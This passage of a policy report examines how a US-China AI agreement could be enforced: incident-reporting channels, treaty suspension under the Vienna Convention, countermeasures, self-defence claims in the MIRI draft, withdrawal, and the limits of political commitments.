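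Governments cannot share information about incidents that companies have not reported to them. Triolo says that both countries would need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on a threshold for notifying each other. They would also need technical staff to run the channel. The July attack lasted three days, so a report filed at California's 15-day deadline could not have helped anyone stop it. Under the California and New York laws, companies report to state officials, so Washington would need a federal rule or an arrangement with the states to get the reports.

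Governments can use a communication channel to make accusations as well as give warnings. According to War on the Rocks, President Barack Obama used the hotline with Moscow in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. Putin did not have to admit anything, and no one had to rule on whether the accusation was true.

### What a breach allows

If one country materially breaches a two-country treaty, Article 60 of the Vienna Convention lets the other suspend or end the treaty on its own. In a larger treaty, a member especially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator without the other members' agreement. A state must normally notify the other parties and wait three months before acting, except in cases of special urgency. One late report about a small experiment would probably not be a material breach, but a secret government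 programme of banned research would be.

Suspending a treaty is a poor remedy for a breach of a research limit. If China ran a secret programme and the United States suspended the treaty in response, American laboratories could start the same research, adding to the danger both countries wanted to prevent.

Countermeasures leave the treaty in place. A state could withhold chips that it had promised to supply until the violator stopped. The International Law Commission requires the injured state to demand compliance and offer to negotiate first, though it may take urgent steps to protect its rights before doing so. The response must be proportionate, must end when the violator complies and must not involve force. A military strike on a data centre therefore cannot be a countermeasure. The MIRI draft relies instead on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article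 refers to an "armed attack", and many governments would deny that a training run is one.

A state can also leave under the treaty's own conditions, and the agreement continues among the remaining members, as IISD's *Energy Charter Treaty Reform* explains. Leaving does not cancel responsibility for earlier breaches. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters, but the state's scientists would keep what they have learned.

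A political commitment creates no legal obligation, so a government can retaliate for a breach only in ways that were already lawful, such as ending talks or restricting chip exports. China suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but made little use of it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Either government could abandon the AI incident channel just as easily, even over a dispute unrelated to AI.

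The other sanction is damage to a government's reputation, which depends on whether others believe the accusation. If China accused the United States of breaking the Shenzhen understanding, outsiders would have no agreed text to check and nobody to establish the facts. Governments could improve on this without a treaty by naming a technical panel in the commitment and promising to publish its findings.
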